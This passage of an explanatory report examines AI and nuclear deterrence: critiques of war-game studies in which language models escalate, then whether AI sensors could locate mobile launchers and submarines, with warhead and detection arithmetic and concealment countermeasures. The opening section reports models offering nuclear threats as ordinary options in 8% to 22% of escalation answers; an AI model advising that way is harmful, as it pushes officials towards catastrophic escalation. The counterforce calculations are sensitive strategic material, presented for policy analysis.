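Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people take the same test, so neither can show that models are more willing to use nuclear weapons than human leaders. Comparing the models' play with the record of real leaders since 1945 would be unfair, because human players also know that a game is not real. League and Dawson add that war games give players a strong bias towards action. A fair comparison would have officials play the same games under the same rules. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with experts, but without nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues left out a human baseline because experts disagree so sharply that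 a baseline would have required answers from a wide range of people.

Panda and Reddie argue that these games provide data on language models, not on the human behaviour behind real conflicts. That is a good reason not to use the games to predict how a war between the United States and China would unfold, but a weaker reason not to use them to study how a model might behave as an adviser.

The scenarios are also simpler than a real crisis. The benchmark did not let a model consult allies, send a private message or ask for more information. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and 14 of 24 arms-control answers. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A fixed list of options can therefore make models look blunter than they would be in open conversation.

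OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these tests, so the exact percentages are out of date. A military system with its own instructions, documents and software tools may also behave differently from the model it is built on. The effect of the setting on models' behavior seems more durable, because researchers have found it in several generations of models since 2024.

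### What the results mean for advice

These experiments give little reason to expect that a model asked a plain question will recommend a nuclear strike. A more likely problem is that it will offer a nuclear threat as an ordinary option. Models in the benchmark did this in 8% to 22% of escalation answers. In Payne's games, nuclear moves seldom made an opponent retreat.

A single answer is also weak evidence of what a model would usually advise, because the next run might recommend the opposite. An analyst who asks once sees one recommendation with a fluent explanation and no sign of this variation. Automation bias makes the problem worse, because an analyst who trusts the first answer is unlikely to ask again.

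The conditions that pushed models towards force are common in real crises, when leaders have a goal, a deadline and a fear of losing everything. Tong Zhao of Princeton University, quoted by Jacobs, says military planners may also have stronger incentives to rely on AI when timelines are extremely short. Tests that use calm, neutral questions could therefore understate the risk.

Models could also influence policy indirectly, through war games that planners use to prepare for a crisis. A language model can referee a game as well as play in it, deciding what each move leads to. If the referee exaggerates the consequences, the game can escalate even when the players are cautious. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) argues that war games that use language models should not inform planning or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit, and that their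 proper use for now is to stress-test the models.

None of these nuclear studies tested how people would affect artificial escalation. They show that two models can escalate against each other when nobody can intervene, but in a real crisis officials would decide whether to act on the software's advice. Officials might reject aggressive recommendations, or fast, confident ones might lead them to act sooner. Jensen and colleagues call for research on whether models' tendencies change the decisions people make. Researchers could test this by having teams of officials play both sides of the same crisis, with AI advisers in some games and without them in others.

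## Can AI find hidden missiles and submarines?

The image-sorting software that the Pentagon uses for ordinary targets could also help it look for an enemy's hidden nuclear weapons. The software is most useful against mobile launchers, which travel by road and can look like other heavy lorries. It helps less against submarines, because very little of a quiet submarine's noise reaches a sensor. Finding a launcher or submarine once is not enough to destroy it, because the attacker has to know where it is when the warhead arrives. To disarm an enemy completely, the attacker has to know this about every weapon at the same time.

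An attacker is unlikely to destroy every launcher, even with excellent tracking. If it has a 99% chance of finding and destroying each of 100 launchers, and the chances are independent, it has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. At 95% per launcher, that chance falls to 0.6%, and five launchers survive on average.

Russia, China and North Korea have mobile launchers for nuclear missiles. The United States has none because officials thought it politically impossible to drive the missiles on public roads, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Better ways to find launchers would therefore mainly expose other countries' forces, while better ways to find submarines could expose America's own.

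### Detecting and identifying launchers

Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a technical assessment, that Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons in peacetime. Other states know where the garrisons are, so they don't need AI to find them. They would have to search for the launchers only after a government sends them out in a crisis.

The attacker then has to detect vehicles, identify the launchers, track them, and hit them. RAND's *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* describes how a high-altitude drone could do the early steps. Its radar would pick out moving vehicles, because motion slightly changes the frequency of a radar echo. Software would discard those that did not look military, and the drone would take a detailed radar image of each remaining vehicle.

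In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies made about 1,500 air strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in 43 days, but they could not reliably identify the launchers (Loss, *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2019). Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces about 20 more. The official US survey of the air war could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. Most of what the aircraft hit seems to have been decoys or vehicles such as tanker lorries, which looked the same as launchers on radar and infrared sensors. US forces prepared far more thoroughly for the 2003 invasion, but no Scuds appeared, so their new methods went untested.

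Since then, the United States has gained many more sensors and begun using machine learning to sort the pictures. Winter-Levy points out that China provides useful training images by parading its launchers through Beijing. AI can also combine different kinds of evidence. An intercepted radio message might point to a district, a radar satellite might show a dozen heavy vehicles there, and a photograph might rule out ten of them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's 2020 report *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* argued that better tracking would come from combining drones, satellites, phone tracking and hacked cameras, with AI directing the search, and that no single sensor would deliver a breakthrough.

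A second, independent sensor removes most false alarms, as in missile warning. Suppose 100 launchers are on the roads among a million lorries. A classifier that recognises 99% of the launchers and mistakes one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher would flag 99 launchers and about 1,000 lorries. If an independent sensor with the same error rates then checked every alert, about 98 launchers and one lorry would remain. But the second check takes time, during which the launchers keep moving.

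Loss doubted that image recognition would ever be reliable enough for a disarming strike. Developers have few pictures of real launchers and many of other vehicles, so a classifier can score well by almost never reporting a launcher. Training on artificial images can cause the opposite mistake, reporting launchers that aren't there. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2019, which weakens these objections. But it is still true, as Loss argued, that no attacker can test its software on an enemy's hidden launchers without risking the war it is preparing for. The Foreign Policy Research Institute adds that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, so there are no recordings of a real dispersal to learn from.

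### Sensor coverage and blind spots

Software can analyse only what a sensor has recorded. In a study that Loss discusses, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated how much of North Korea's road network US sensors could observe. They found that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90% of the roads on up to 50 passes a day, or about one every 29 minutes. Four drones outside North Korean airspace and four inside it could together watch about 97% of the roads continuously.

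Those figures are for coverage, and Loss objects that Lieber and Press assumed analysts would recognise every launcher the sensors captured. AI could help analysts recognise more of them. The result would still not apply to China, which is about 80 times as large as North Korea and has much better air defences against drones.

Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, calculated how well 21 proposed US radar satellites could track mobile missile launchers in China. Each satellite could watch a given place for about 13 minutes before another took over, but roadside obstacles would interrupt the view. A launcher three metres from a row of three-storey buildings would be visible only when the satellite was more than 51 degrees above the horizon, and the radar could not look down more steeply than 70 degrees. Together, these limits would leave less than a one-in-four chance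 of detecting the launcher. Steep hills would have a similar effect, and trees on both sides of the road would hide a launcher almost completely. Moving-target radar would also miss a launcher that stopped or drove at right angles to the beam.

The satellites in Li's study were never launched. The Pentagon planned to field radar satellites for tracking vehicles from 2008 and then from 2015, and Pimpale says the current programme's first launch is planned for 2028. Radar satellites now pass over a given region about once every 30 minutes, according to Pimpale. AI can direct them to the roads where launchers are most likely to be and guess where a launcher will go between passes, but the guesses are useful only if launcher crews are predictable.

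### How many warheads would it take?

After a launcher drops out of view, the area in which it could be grows with the square of the time:

area = π × (speed × time since last sighting)²

A launcher moving at 40 km/h could be up to 20 km away after 30 minutes, somewhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. If each warhead destroys launchers within 3 km, it covers about 28 square kilometres, and an attacker would need at least 44 warheads to cover the circle. Circles leave gaps unless they overlap, so Li counts only 2*r*² per warhead, where *r* is the distance at which it destroys a launcher. That is 18 square kilometres here, which raises the number to about 70. After five minutes, the launcher's circle is only 35 square kilometres, and one warhead aimed at the centre would cover 81% of it.

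The attacker also has to allow for the missile's flight time, which Li assumes is 14 minutes from a submarine 4,000 km away. The table applies the same formula to a launcher moving at 40 km/h and assumes, for illustration, that people take 16 minutes to analyse the sighting and order a strike.

| Situation | Last sighting to impact | Area to cover | Warheads, with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People take 16 minutes, then the missile flies for 14 | 30 minutes | 1,257 km² | About 70 |
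| AI cuts the 16 minutes to one | 15 minutes | 314 km² | About 17 |
| A weapon is already close, or changes its aim in flight | 5 minutes | 35 km² | About 2 |

In this example, faster analysis cuts the number of warheads needed by three-quarters. It cannot shorten the missile's flight, so almost all the remaining uncertainty arises after launch. To reach the five-minute case, the attacker would need armed drones nearby or warheads that can receive new coordinates and steer towards them. Conventional weapons need even more recent information because they destroy a much smaller area.

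Striking many launchers at once is harder still, because the attacker cannot wait for a fresh sighting of all of them, as it could for a single launcher. If satellites pass every 30 minutes and the attacker fires everything at a set time, its last sightings will be 15 minutes old on average at launch and 29 minutes old at impact.

Roads reduce the number of warheads, because a launcher that cannot leave the road can be in fewer places. Li estimated that China had 0.17 km of standard road per square kilometre, which means about 214 km of road inside the 30-minute circle. Each warhead would cover 6 km of that, so 36 would be enough. Li's own results use a 100-kiloton warhead that destroys launchers within 2.875 km, and a launcher that drives throughout the missile's 14-minute flight:

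| Launcher's speed | Warheads needed, average road density | Warheads needed, very dense roads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2 | 4 |
| 40 km/h | 8 | 16 |
| 90 km/h | 40 | 80 |

Li concluded that the United States could destroy 20 Chinese launchers, the expected size of the force in 2007, if it knew where they all were when it fired. China's missile force and road network have both grown since. If each launcher required 8 to 16 warheads, the roughly 1,000 warheads on deployed US submarines would be enough for 62 to 125 launchers, with none left for silos or bases. An attacker with few warheads to spare therefore gains the most from AI that narrows the search.

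### How launchers can stay hidden

A defender can undo much of this with simple measures. Crews can shelter during satellite passes and drive only between them. Pimpale, drawing on a 2025 paper by the physicist Thomas MacDonald, notes that this tactic stops working as constellations grow and the gaps between passes disappear. Crews can also use mountain roads, where slopes block radar that looks in from the side. Cameras can look straight down into a valley, but only by day and in clear weather.

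Tunnels are probably the best protection. Metal mesh with small enough holes blocks radar the way the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves, and opaque fabric on top blocks cameras. Ukraine has built mesh tunnels over roads to stop drones. Pimpale estimates that a defender could cover a few hundred miles of remote road within months.

Attackers could respond with satellites that use lasers to detect exhaust gases leaking through the mesh. Defenders could then seal and ventilate the tunnels or switch to electric launchers. Each step costs the defender more, and Pimpale compares the result to the huge shelter networks that the United States considered for its MX missile in the 1980s and abandoned. The launchers might survive, but the force would be expensive and could no longer move freely.

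If a defender sends out three convincing decoys for each launcher, the attacker has to track and strike four times as many vehicles. Jammers can drown out a radar signal, but transmitting reveals their position. Launchers can also drive faster, and Li calculates that going from 40 to 90 km/h makes a strike five times as expensive.

Other countermeasures attack the software. Loss warns that data poisoning could corrupt what it learns from. A government that knows its parades supply training images could, for instance, parade launchers that differ slightly from the ones it uses in the field. The Foreign Policy Research Institute expects defenders to use AI to fabricate images, voices and messages that give a false picture of where missiles are and how ready they are. A state needs good AI for such fabrications, but not for netting, decoys or better drivers. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House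 technology official who appeared on 80,000 Hours with Winter-Levy, thinks some of the most useful countermeasures are old-fashioned.

### How sonar finds submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most light, so navies search mainly by sound. Passive sonar listens for a submarine's machinery and propeller without revealing the listener. It gives only the direction of a noise, so the listener usually has to manoeuvre to work out the distance. Active sonar sends a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can detect a silent submarine. But a submarine can hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can detect the echo, so it can turn away before the searcher detects it. Pimpale puts the range of low-frequency active sonar at roughly 50 to 100 km.

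The United States once tracked Soviet submarines very well because they were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy had placed microphones on the seabed. A former commander of the Pacific Fleet recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) argues that the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China. Submarines have become so quiet that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

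Stefanick reports a Chinese naval study that calculated how far away US listening systems could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250-km-wide exit to the Pacific.

| Listening system | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Large array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

These ranges are modelled, and they vary widely with conditions at sea. Spanning the strait would take two seabed arrays at the longest range for a slow submarine and 25 at the shortest. The strait is also one of the easier places to search, because it is narrow and navies already watch it.

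The noise of the sea changes constantly. In deep parts of the South China Sea, it varies by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Near Hainan Island, where China bases missile submarines, a small change in direction can weaken a sound by an extra factor of 100 to 1,000. Shipping has made the Barents Sea, where Russian submarines patrol, about ten times noisier every decade.

### What AI changes in signal processing

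AI can help sonar operators by learning what the background sounds like, recognising faint patterns and combining data from many listening devices. But submarine detection involves the same trade-off between missed targets and false alarms as missile warning, on a much larger scale. A sensor searching a large area may make a million decisions an hour about whether a signal comes from a submarine. If it wrongly reports a submarine once in 10,000 decisions, it produces 100 false alarms an hour.

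False alarms also interfere with tracking, because software that links detections into a possible path can link several false ones into the path of a submarine that does not exist. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking software fails even with unlimited computing power. Better software can raise that limit by rejecting more false alarms, but it cannot recover a signal that has faded into the noise before reaching the sensor.

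In a simple model where sound spreads equally in all directions, its strength falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the detection range means recognising a signal four times fainter. A tenfold rise in background noise cuts the range to about a third. Under this model, listening software in the Barents Sea would have to become ten times more sensitive every decade just to keep its range. Real seas bend and reflect sound, so the figures will differ from place to place.

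AI would do best if it received raw data from many sensors and looked for a possible path in the combined data before deciding whether any single signal was a submarine. This method finds weaker targets and produces fewer false tracks, but it requires the sensors to send far more data through links that an enemy can jam or cut. Pimpale is much more optimistic than Stefanick about finding submarines overall, but both expect submarines to keep their advantage if better signal processing is the only change.

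### The size of the search

American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean to hide in. Suppose a drone travels at 20 km/h and detects any submarine within 5 km. It would search a strip 10 km wide, or 4,800 square kilometres a day. One hundred drones would need about 42 days to cover 20 million square kilometres once.

The submarine moves too, and may enter an area that the drones have already searched. Stefanick uses a standard model of random search for this case:

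chance of detection by time *t* = 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

Here *T* is the time one complete sweep would take. A 95% chance of finding the submarine takes about 3*T*, or 125 days for the 100 drones, and a 99% chance takes 4.6*T*. Finding it with 95% probability in a single day would take about 12,500 drones, before allowing for false alarms, breakdowns or evasion. AI that doubled each drone's detection range would halve that number.

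To follow a submarine after detection, a pursuer using passive sonar has to be fast enough to manoeuvre for a better fix while staying quiet. Underwater drones have little endurance at such speeds, and they may reveal their position when they communicate. Stefanick therefore thinks they are unlikely to trail missile submarines reliably and covertly in the next decade or two. Pimpale thinks AI could solve the problem of steering without a crew, and that small reactors or other nuclear power sources could extend the drones' range.

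Surface drones can already stay at sea longer. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA built a prototype called *Sea Hunter* to trail submarines. According to an article for the Naval Submarine League, it was meant to travel 10,000 nautical miles at 12 knots, which would take about 35 days. But the other side can easily find and attack a ship on the surface.

Russia and China keep their missile submarines closer to home, in protected areas known as bastions. The crew of a US submarine hunting there would know roughly where to look, but would have to work among enemy aircraft, mines and sensors. Stefanick treats this as two simultaneous searches, in which the intruder looks for missile submarines while the defenders look for the intruder. If the defenders find intruders three times as fast as an intruder finds missile submarines, they have a 75% chance of detecting the intruder first. A missile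 submarine can also lead a pursuer past its own side's sensors, a tactic that Cold War analysts called "delousing".

An attacker could avoid the search by waiting outside a port and following each submarine as it leaves, or by attaching a tracking device to the hull. But defenders are strongest at their ports, and underwater robots can inspect hulls for devices. A tracking device must also emit a signal strong enough for its owner to detect, so the submarine's own navy could detect it too.

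### Wakes, magnetism and light

Submarines leave traces other than sound, and navies have been trying to exploit them for decades.

| Method | What it detects | Reported reach | Projection or claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic sensor | Distortion of the Earth's magnetic field by a steel hull | About 1 km | 6 km with quantum sensors | The signal fades very quickly with distance |
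| Electric-field sensor | Fields from the different metals in a hull | Tens of metres | Mainly useful in mines | Too short for a search |
| Radar satellite | Traces of the submarine's wake on the surface | Some submarines in some conditions | Near-continuous global coverage | Slow, deep submarines leave weaker traces |
| Laser satellite (lidar) | Light reflected by the hull | Depths to 200 m, according to Pimpale | 500 m, under development in China | Cloud, sea ice and depth |

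A submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance. A sensor that detects a submarine at 1 km must therefore be 216 times more sensitive to detect it at 6 km, and 216,000 times more sensitive to detect it at 60 km. AI may help separate the signal from natural magnetic noise, but even large improvements in sensitivity add little range. A more sensitive sensor is also easier to fool with a decoy, because the decoy needs to produce only a weak field.

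Satellites would change the search much more, because they could scan whole oceans without a known starting point. Stefanick found no demonstrated space-based sensor that was sensitive enough, gave few enough false alarms and passed over often enough to follow submarines. There is evidence that radar can sometimes detect a submarine's effects on the sea surface, but no public evidence that it can reliably follow a missile submarine moving slowly at great depth.

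Lidar can detect even a stationary submarine, which leaves no wake. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could wait for clear weather before using it. That is easier over one small sea than over two oceans. If ten submarines were far apart and each had a one-in-three chance of being under clear sky, the chance of clear sky over all ten at once would be about one in 59,000. The attacker would have to find them on different days and then keep following them, which raises the problem of underwater drones again.

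Pimpale also raises the possibility of detecting neutrinos, particles that every working reactor emits and no shield can stop. Nearly all of them also pass through detectors, and one of the best-known neutrino detectors holds about 50,000 tons of water. Pimpale hopes that quantum effects could allow much smaller detectors but does not know whether this is physically possible.

### How submarines can stay hidden

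Defenders can use the sea's complexity against a searcher. They can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, and at long range in shallow water the sound is hard to tell from a real submarine. Russia has advertised a drone called Surrogat that imitates a submarine and has a range of 1,400 km, although nobody outside Russia can confirm how well it works. Every decoy that a hunter investigates lengthens the search and gives the defenders more time to find the hunter.

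Russia and China are also building seabed sensor networks to detect intruders in their bastions. Defenders can use loud active sonar there because they have less need to hide. Clark and Walton, of the Hudson Institute, expect longer-range active sonar to force US submarines to rely more on jamming and deception, and their crews to "learn how to use noise, rather than avoid it".

The US Navy is replacing its Ohio-class missile submarines, probably the quietest nuclear submarines in the world, with the Columbia class, which should be even harder to detect. A boat that is already quieter than its surroundings gains little from further quieting, so most further improvement will probably come from good maintenance, slower speeds and better warning of nearby hunters.

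Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will likely remain able to retaliate for the next 20 years and beyond. A Hoover Institution study finds that China is getting better at looking for submarines but that US boats are still good at avoiding detection.

### Could AI research produce much better sensors?

All these forecasts would be less reliable if AI sped up the development of sensors as well as the analysis of their data. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that this could happen by the mid-2030s. AI would do most of the design, testing and paperwork behind military hardware and cut its cost about tenfold. A country with a large lead could then afford dense constellations of radar and lidar satellites, plus fleets of underwater drones. In the longer assessment, Pimpale estimates that the country could build enough of these systems in two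 to four years to track submarines, while a rival would need five to seven years to field a new submarine.

The tenfold saving depends on how much of the cost is office work. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and 21% to 22% on administration. If AI made both free and changed nothing else, 31% to 51% of the cost would remain, so prices would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects savings on the rest too, because it includes engineers' wages and parts whose price mostly reflects development costs. A tenfold cut would require AI to remove most of the remaining cost. Pimpale acknowledges that mass production relies on unwritten practical knowledge and that physical experiments would limit the pace.

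The software may come sooner than Pimpale assumed. The longer assessment forecast that AI would complete tasks lasting several days on its own in the early 2030s, but AI agents already often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Signal processing and drone navigation are largely software problems, so they could improve quickly. But satellites still require factories and rockets, and developers still have to test sensors at sea.

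Stefanick and Pimpale disagree mainly about whether defenders could keep up. Stefanick expects the United States, Russia and China to improve at similar rates, and thinks new technology will help each protect submarines near home before it helps anyone hunt them far away. Pimpale imagines one country so far ahead that its rivals cannot respond in time. Winter-Levy accepts that a country's forces can be vulnerable for a time, as Soviet submarines were between the 1960s and 1980s, but doubts that an attacker could be confident of finding every submarine and launcher at once.

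Speed alone would not defeat every countermeasure. A rival with poor AI could still cover its roads, play recordings underwater, or send its submarines deeper and under the Arctic ice. Pimpale's case is therefore strongest for launchers caught before their owner has protected them, and weakest for American submarines in the open ocean, where an attacker would need several unproven sensors to work together.

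Public evidence cannot rule out a secret advance. A navy can test a new sensor on its own submarines in secret, and it would have strong reason not to reveal a success. The admiral's account of tracking the Soviet fleet, for example, appeared in a journal in 2005, more than a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed.

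## What happens if a state believes its nuclear forces can be found?

A government that suspects that a rival is tracking its missiles and submarines cannot easily wait for proof, because the first proof might be an attack. It can build more weapons, prepare to fire them sooner, scatter them, or give more people the power to launch them. These steps make a surprise attack less attractive, but most of them also raise the risk of an accidental war. A government may take these steps even if its rival's sensors do not work.

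### What a disarming strike requires

Strategists call an attack that removes an enemy's whole ability to retaliate a "splendid first strike". Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that an attacker could do this by destroying every weapon, cutting the links between the enemy's leaders and their forces, or building defences that stop the surviving missiles. An attacker would probably have to combine all three methods, because none is likely to work completely. Pimpale adds that the attacker's leaders must also overcome their reluctance to start a nuclear war.

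| Obstacle | What the attacker has to do | How AI could help | Why it stays hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Hit the silos, or disrupt the warning system, before leaders can fire | Find software flaws that confuse or delay warnings | Even a missile on a low, fast path needs about 10 minutes to fly 2,000 km |
| Silos | Score almost a direct hit on each one | Speed up the design of more accurate missiles | Planners may need two warheads per silo |
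| Mobile launchers | Know where each one is at impact | Sort images and predict routes | Tunnels and decoys are simple defences |
| Submarines | Find and sink every boat at sea within minutes | Combine faint signals from many sensors | Very little noise reaches a sensor |
| Command system | Stop surviving crews from receiving orders | Help hackers break into networks | Some bunkers lie 700 metres underground |
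| Surviving missiles | Shoot down whatever the enemy still launches | Tell warheads from decoys and cut the cost of interceptors | Decoys cost less than interceptors |

The attacker also has to get the timing right. If it sinks the submarines first, the sudden loss of several boats could prompt their government to fire its silo missiles. If it fires at the silos first, submarine crews may have ten minutes or more to react.

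Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation either. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. A commander who concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country opens the letter, which may contain an order to retaliate.

### Missile defence after a first strike

A first strike does not have to destroy every enemy weapon if missile defences can stop the missiles that survive. Other nuclear powers can therefore see such defences as part of a plan to attack. The United States is building a system called Golden Dome, a network of satellites, high-energy weapons and interceptor missiles. It is expected to cost $185 billion, with a first capability in 2028 and the full system in 2035, according to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*. Some analysts expect it to cost about $3.5 trillion. Winter-Levy thinks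 even that much might buy a defence against North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

If a defence stopped each incoming warhead 90% of the time, an average of 20 out of 200 would get through. If a first strike had left the enemy with only 20 warheads, an average of two would get through, and there would be a 12% chance that none did. A defence that could not stop a full attack might therefore look useful to a government that planned to strike first.

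The enemy could add decoys. With nine for each warhead, those 20 warheads would become 200 targets. It could also avoid the shield by smuggling in small nuclear devices or using underwater weapons such as Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is developing.

### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose an attacker has the same chance *p* of finding and sinking each of *n* submarines at sea, and its success against one boat does not affect its chances against the others. Then:

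chance that no submarine survives = *p*ⁿ

| Submarines at sea | *p* = 0.90 | *p* = 0.95 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 98% |
| 6 | 53% | 74% | 94% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |

If a state has ten submarines and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, the attacker has a 40% chance of missing at least one. Winter-Levy says one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If the state also had 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying every submarine and launcher would fall to 22%.

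Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of sinking each of ten submarines. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of sinking all ten is about 35%, but the outcomes may be linked, and the real chance could be much higher or lower. If the only doubt is whether a new sensor works at all, the attacker sinks either every submarine or none, and its chance of sinking all ten is 90%. If it instead has nine hunters that never miss, each submarine still faces a 90% risk, but one always escapes, so the chance of sinking all ten is zero.

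Submarines of the same design share the same weaknesses, so a method that finds one may find them all. But the loss of one submarine could also alert the others, which would make them harder to find.

The attacker cannot rule out an unnoticed flaw by rehearsing, so it also has to allow for one. If there is a 20% chance that its whole system would fail during the attack, the 60% in the table falls to 48%.

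A small force is more exposed because an attacker has fewer targets to destroy. Britain carries all its nuclear weapons on submarines and usually keeps one at sea, so an attacker with a 90% chance of sinking that boat has a 90% chance of disarming the force on patrol. Adding boats helps less than making each one harder to find. To bring the chance of losing every boat below 5%, a navy would need 29 at sea if each faced a 90% risk of being sunk, but five if each faced a 50% risk.

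China's nuclear forces are more exposed in peacetime than the size of its arsenal suggests. China has six missile submarines, according to CSIS's *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?*, and keeps most of its warheads in storage. Kristensen (2026) estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that about 34 warheads might have been on missiles in January 2026. In a crisis China could load many more, but a rival might interpret this as preparation for an attack.

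### Will AI end mutual vulnerability?

Nuclear powers are mutually vulnerable when each could devastate the other even after suffering a first strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think this condition will probably last. Part of their argument is technical, but much of it concerns what a leader would be willing to believe. Lalwani imagines officials telling a president that AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. To act on this, the president would have to trust a system untested in war and fire hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons.

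History gives some reason to doubt that a state would attack just because it gained a nuclear advantage. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did, and its leaders did not launch a preventive attack, partly because they thought the public would not tolerate one. Armed forces also take time to test new technology and change their plans, so a sudden advance in AI would not immediately produce a usable weapon.

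Academics and US policymakers often disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy every enemy weapon. The most common view among academics is that a strike that destroyed 90% of Russian or Chinese weapons would be pointless, because the other 10% could still devastate the United States. US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the reasoning that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

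A simple calculation shows why that difference matters in a crisis. Suppose a leader expects to lose *A* cities by striking first and *B* cities if the enemy strikes first. Waiting costs nothing if no attack comes. Counting only those cities, striking first looks better when:

chance that the enemy will attack > *A* / *B*

If a first strike would save only one of 20 cities, a leader trying only to minimize the expected loss of cities would strike only if more than 95% sure that an attack was coming. If it would cut the loss from 20 cities to two, a chance above 10% would be enough. Real leaders would also consider the people they would kill and the possibility that the estimate was wrong. But better tracking can increase the pressure to strike first long before a strike could destroy all of the enemy's nuclear weapons.

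Pimpale argues that an attacker's reluctance to kill may weaken too. Accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads that cause little fallout, and Pimpale estimates that a first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That lower toll depends on nearly everything going right. If a single submarine escaped, its retaliation could kill millions on the attacker's side.

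Pimpale's main argument is about cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, building missiles is the cheaper way to compete. Defence would become cheaper if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same. But that is a hundredfold cut, and Pimpale forecasts savings of about tenfold, which would make the two prices equal. Decoys, or the need to fire several interceptors at each warhead, would then restore the missile's advantage.

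Others think the change has already begun. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that AI, combined with space sensors, drones and hacked phones, can now track mobile targets that nobody could reliably follow until recently, including submarines and many missiles. Bracken compares this to car insurers that learn a customer's habits through a phone app. The comparison fits submarines less well than some other targets, because the customer has agreed to carry a device that reports his or her position, while a submarine crew tries to avoid giving off any signal.

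AI can also help a state hide its nuclear forces. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts two views. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang fear that a rival's very advanced AI could make a disarming strike possible. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, expects AI to work as a "fog of war machine" that fills the enemy's sensors with convincing fakes, which would allow deterrence to hold.

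Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that states' beliefs about AI matter as well as its real abilities. An attacker that overrates its tracking software might gamble on a strike that fails, and a defender that overrates the attacker's software might take dangerous and unnecessary precautions. Experience can correct such beliefs, but no state gains experience of disarming a nuclear power.

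AI makes mistaken beliefs about whether nuclear forces can be found harder to correct, because much of the progress in AI is hard to see. A rival can see new satellites or a fleet of underwater drones and prepare for them, but it may not notice that analysts have started getting far more information from images they already had. Winter-Levy thinks such an advance could leave the other side vulnerable until it responded. Because these advances are hard to see, a worried government can never be sure its forces are safe.

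### How an exposed state might respond

Uncertainty about whether a state's nuclear forces can be found tends to restrain an attacker, who needs to be nearly certain of finding them before striking. It also tends to alarm the state that owns them, which may act on a modest suspicion that they can be found. Deterrence could therefore survive the spread of AI, while the precautions states take to preserve it make the world more dangerous.

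The most obvious precaution is to build more weapons. Each additional silo, launcher or submarine gives the attacker another target that it must destroy. But rivals may read the increase as a bid for superiority and build more themselves. Pimpale adds that the defender could lose this race if its rival's AI made each new silo cheaper to destroy than to build.

Launch on warning is quicker to adopt, but it makes a false alarm more dangerous. A state can also move its launchers out of their garrisons and send more submarines to sea. This makes the force harder to destroy, but it is also what a state would do before attacking. Winter-Levy warns of accidents if crews drive faster to avoid detection or cut back on radio messages. Submarines with longer-range missiles can disperse with less risk, because they can threaten distant targets from protected waters. China's older submarine missile, which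 it tested over its full range in July 2026, cannot reach the continental United States from waters near China. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pentagon believes China has replaced it on patrol with a longer-range model.

A state could go further and loosen control over the launch of its weapons. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that an enemy could delay a US response by killing the president, the only person who can order a launch. If AI made such an assassination easier, the United States might give launch authority to more people. Other states might build systems that fire unless leaders cancel the launch at regular intervals. Goldstein and Salib call such measures "extraordinarily dangerous". If leaders had to cancel once a day, with a one-in-a-million chance of failing each time,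 the risk of an unintended launch over 30 years would be about 1%.

Horowitz expects states to avoid risky automation if they trust their second-strike capability, but thinks vulnerable states such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, are more tempted by it. North Korea announced in 2022 that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, it would strike "automatically and immediately", according to West Point's Modern War Institute.

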